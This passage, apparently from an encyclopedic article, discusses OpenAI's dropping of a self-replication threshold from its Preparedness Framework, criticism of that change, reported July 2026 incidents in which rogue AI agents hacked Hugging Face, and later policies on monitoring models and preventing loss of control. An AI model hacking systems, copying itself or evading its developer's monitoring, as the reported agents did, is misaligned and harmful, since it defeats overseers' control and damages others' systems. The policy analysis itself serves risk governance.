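OpenAI has since given up substantial training time and computing power for safety in other areas. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the July attack on Hugging Face, reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks. It also estimates that monitoring the company's models uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

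### Criticism of the downgrade

Mowshowitz objected as soon as version 2 came out. He thought it was clearly untrue that the threat from autonomy was too immature to track, and cited RepliBench as evidence that models were close to replicating. RepliBench itself drew a weaker conclusion, though AISI's later results were closer to his view.

Mowshowitz objects more broadly to OpenAI's requirement that an ability have a specific path to severe harm before the company tracks it. He considers it a doomed strategy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", above all where a model can act and replicate by itself. A system that adapts to obstacles may find a path that nobody has written down. He also regretted that OpenAI had removed "unknown unknowns", its 2023 process for looking for risks outside the named categories, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal,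 arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

A company can set a threshold for an ability without predicting every use of it, as OpenAI did in 2023, even though it can't write a test for a harm that nobody has thought of. The drawback is that false alarms can be very disruptive. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could support a few copies of itself might have brought development to a halt, even if those copies were only a nuisance. A threshold with a milder consequence, such as a ban on publishing the weights until more tests are complete, would make false alarms much less disruptive. It would still prevent the mistake that is hardest to undo, which is publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

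Version 2 also removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had not affected how it ran the policy. Mowshowitz answered that they helped people judge how far a model had progressed. The old Medium level was a useful halfway point for replication, because a model that can obtain money and servers has part of what it needs.

The July incidents support each side in part. Several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the level of danger at which OpenAI had promised to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). But the agents did their damage by hacking, which OpenAI already tracked, and this gives some support to its view that cybersecurity is the category to watch.

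But tracking the ability did not prevent the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had mainly monitored models in internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Moving replication back onto the tracked list would likewise achieve little unless OpenAI improved its tests and monitoring.

### Policies after the 2026 warnings

OpenAI does not appear to have restored a replication threshold since July 2026. In August it promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and called for an approach that went beyond it, but when it classified Astra in September, it still referred to the April 2025 framework.

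OpenAI's later announcements have concentrated on keeping models under control while it trains and uses them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and close monitoring.

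In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called at the end of November for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first requirement OpenAI suggests is that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough.

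These measures should make it harder for a model to leave a developer's machines unnoticed. They do little about copies running on downloaded or stolen weights, because the developer can't monitor those. A threshold for replication would be most useful earlier, when a company is deciding whether to publish the weights or how heavily to guard them.

Anthropic's October warning also weakens the reason OpenAI gave in 2025. Researchers have now measured how often agents complete the whole copying sequence, and Anthropic has described a specific path through household devices, with estimates of how fast copies might spread. The threat model still lacks measurements of what copies could earn and how quickly defenders would remove them, but it is much more developed than it was in April 2025.

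Governments and international bodies still list the risk, usually as part of a wider category. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a group of experts published in February, covers it under loss of control. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They wrote before the July incidents and Anthropic's warning.

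The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, which is one of four risks that developers who sign the code must always assess. METR based its example policy mainly on this code. METR explains that developers define their own risk levels, and that at least one level for each risk must be beyond what their models can already do. A company could therefore define its loss-of-control levels in terms of AI research and have no separate level for replication.

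OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code. The framework lists deception and self-improvement among the things that might lead to loss of control, but not self-replication. OpenAI calls its levels for loss of control "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. One example at the highest level is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it, but that level describes a model better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. Palisade's results with small models suggest that a model could begin to replicate on poorly defended machines long before it reached that level.
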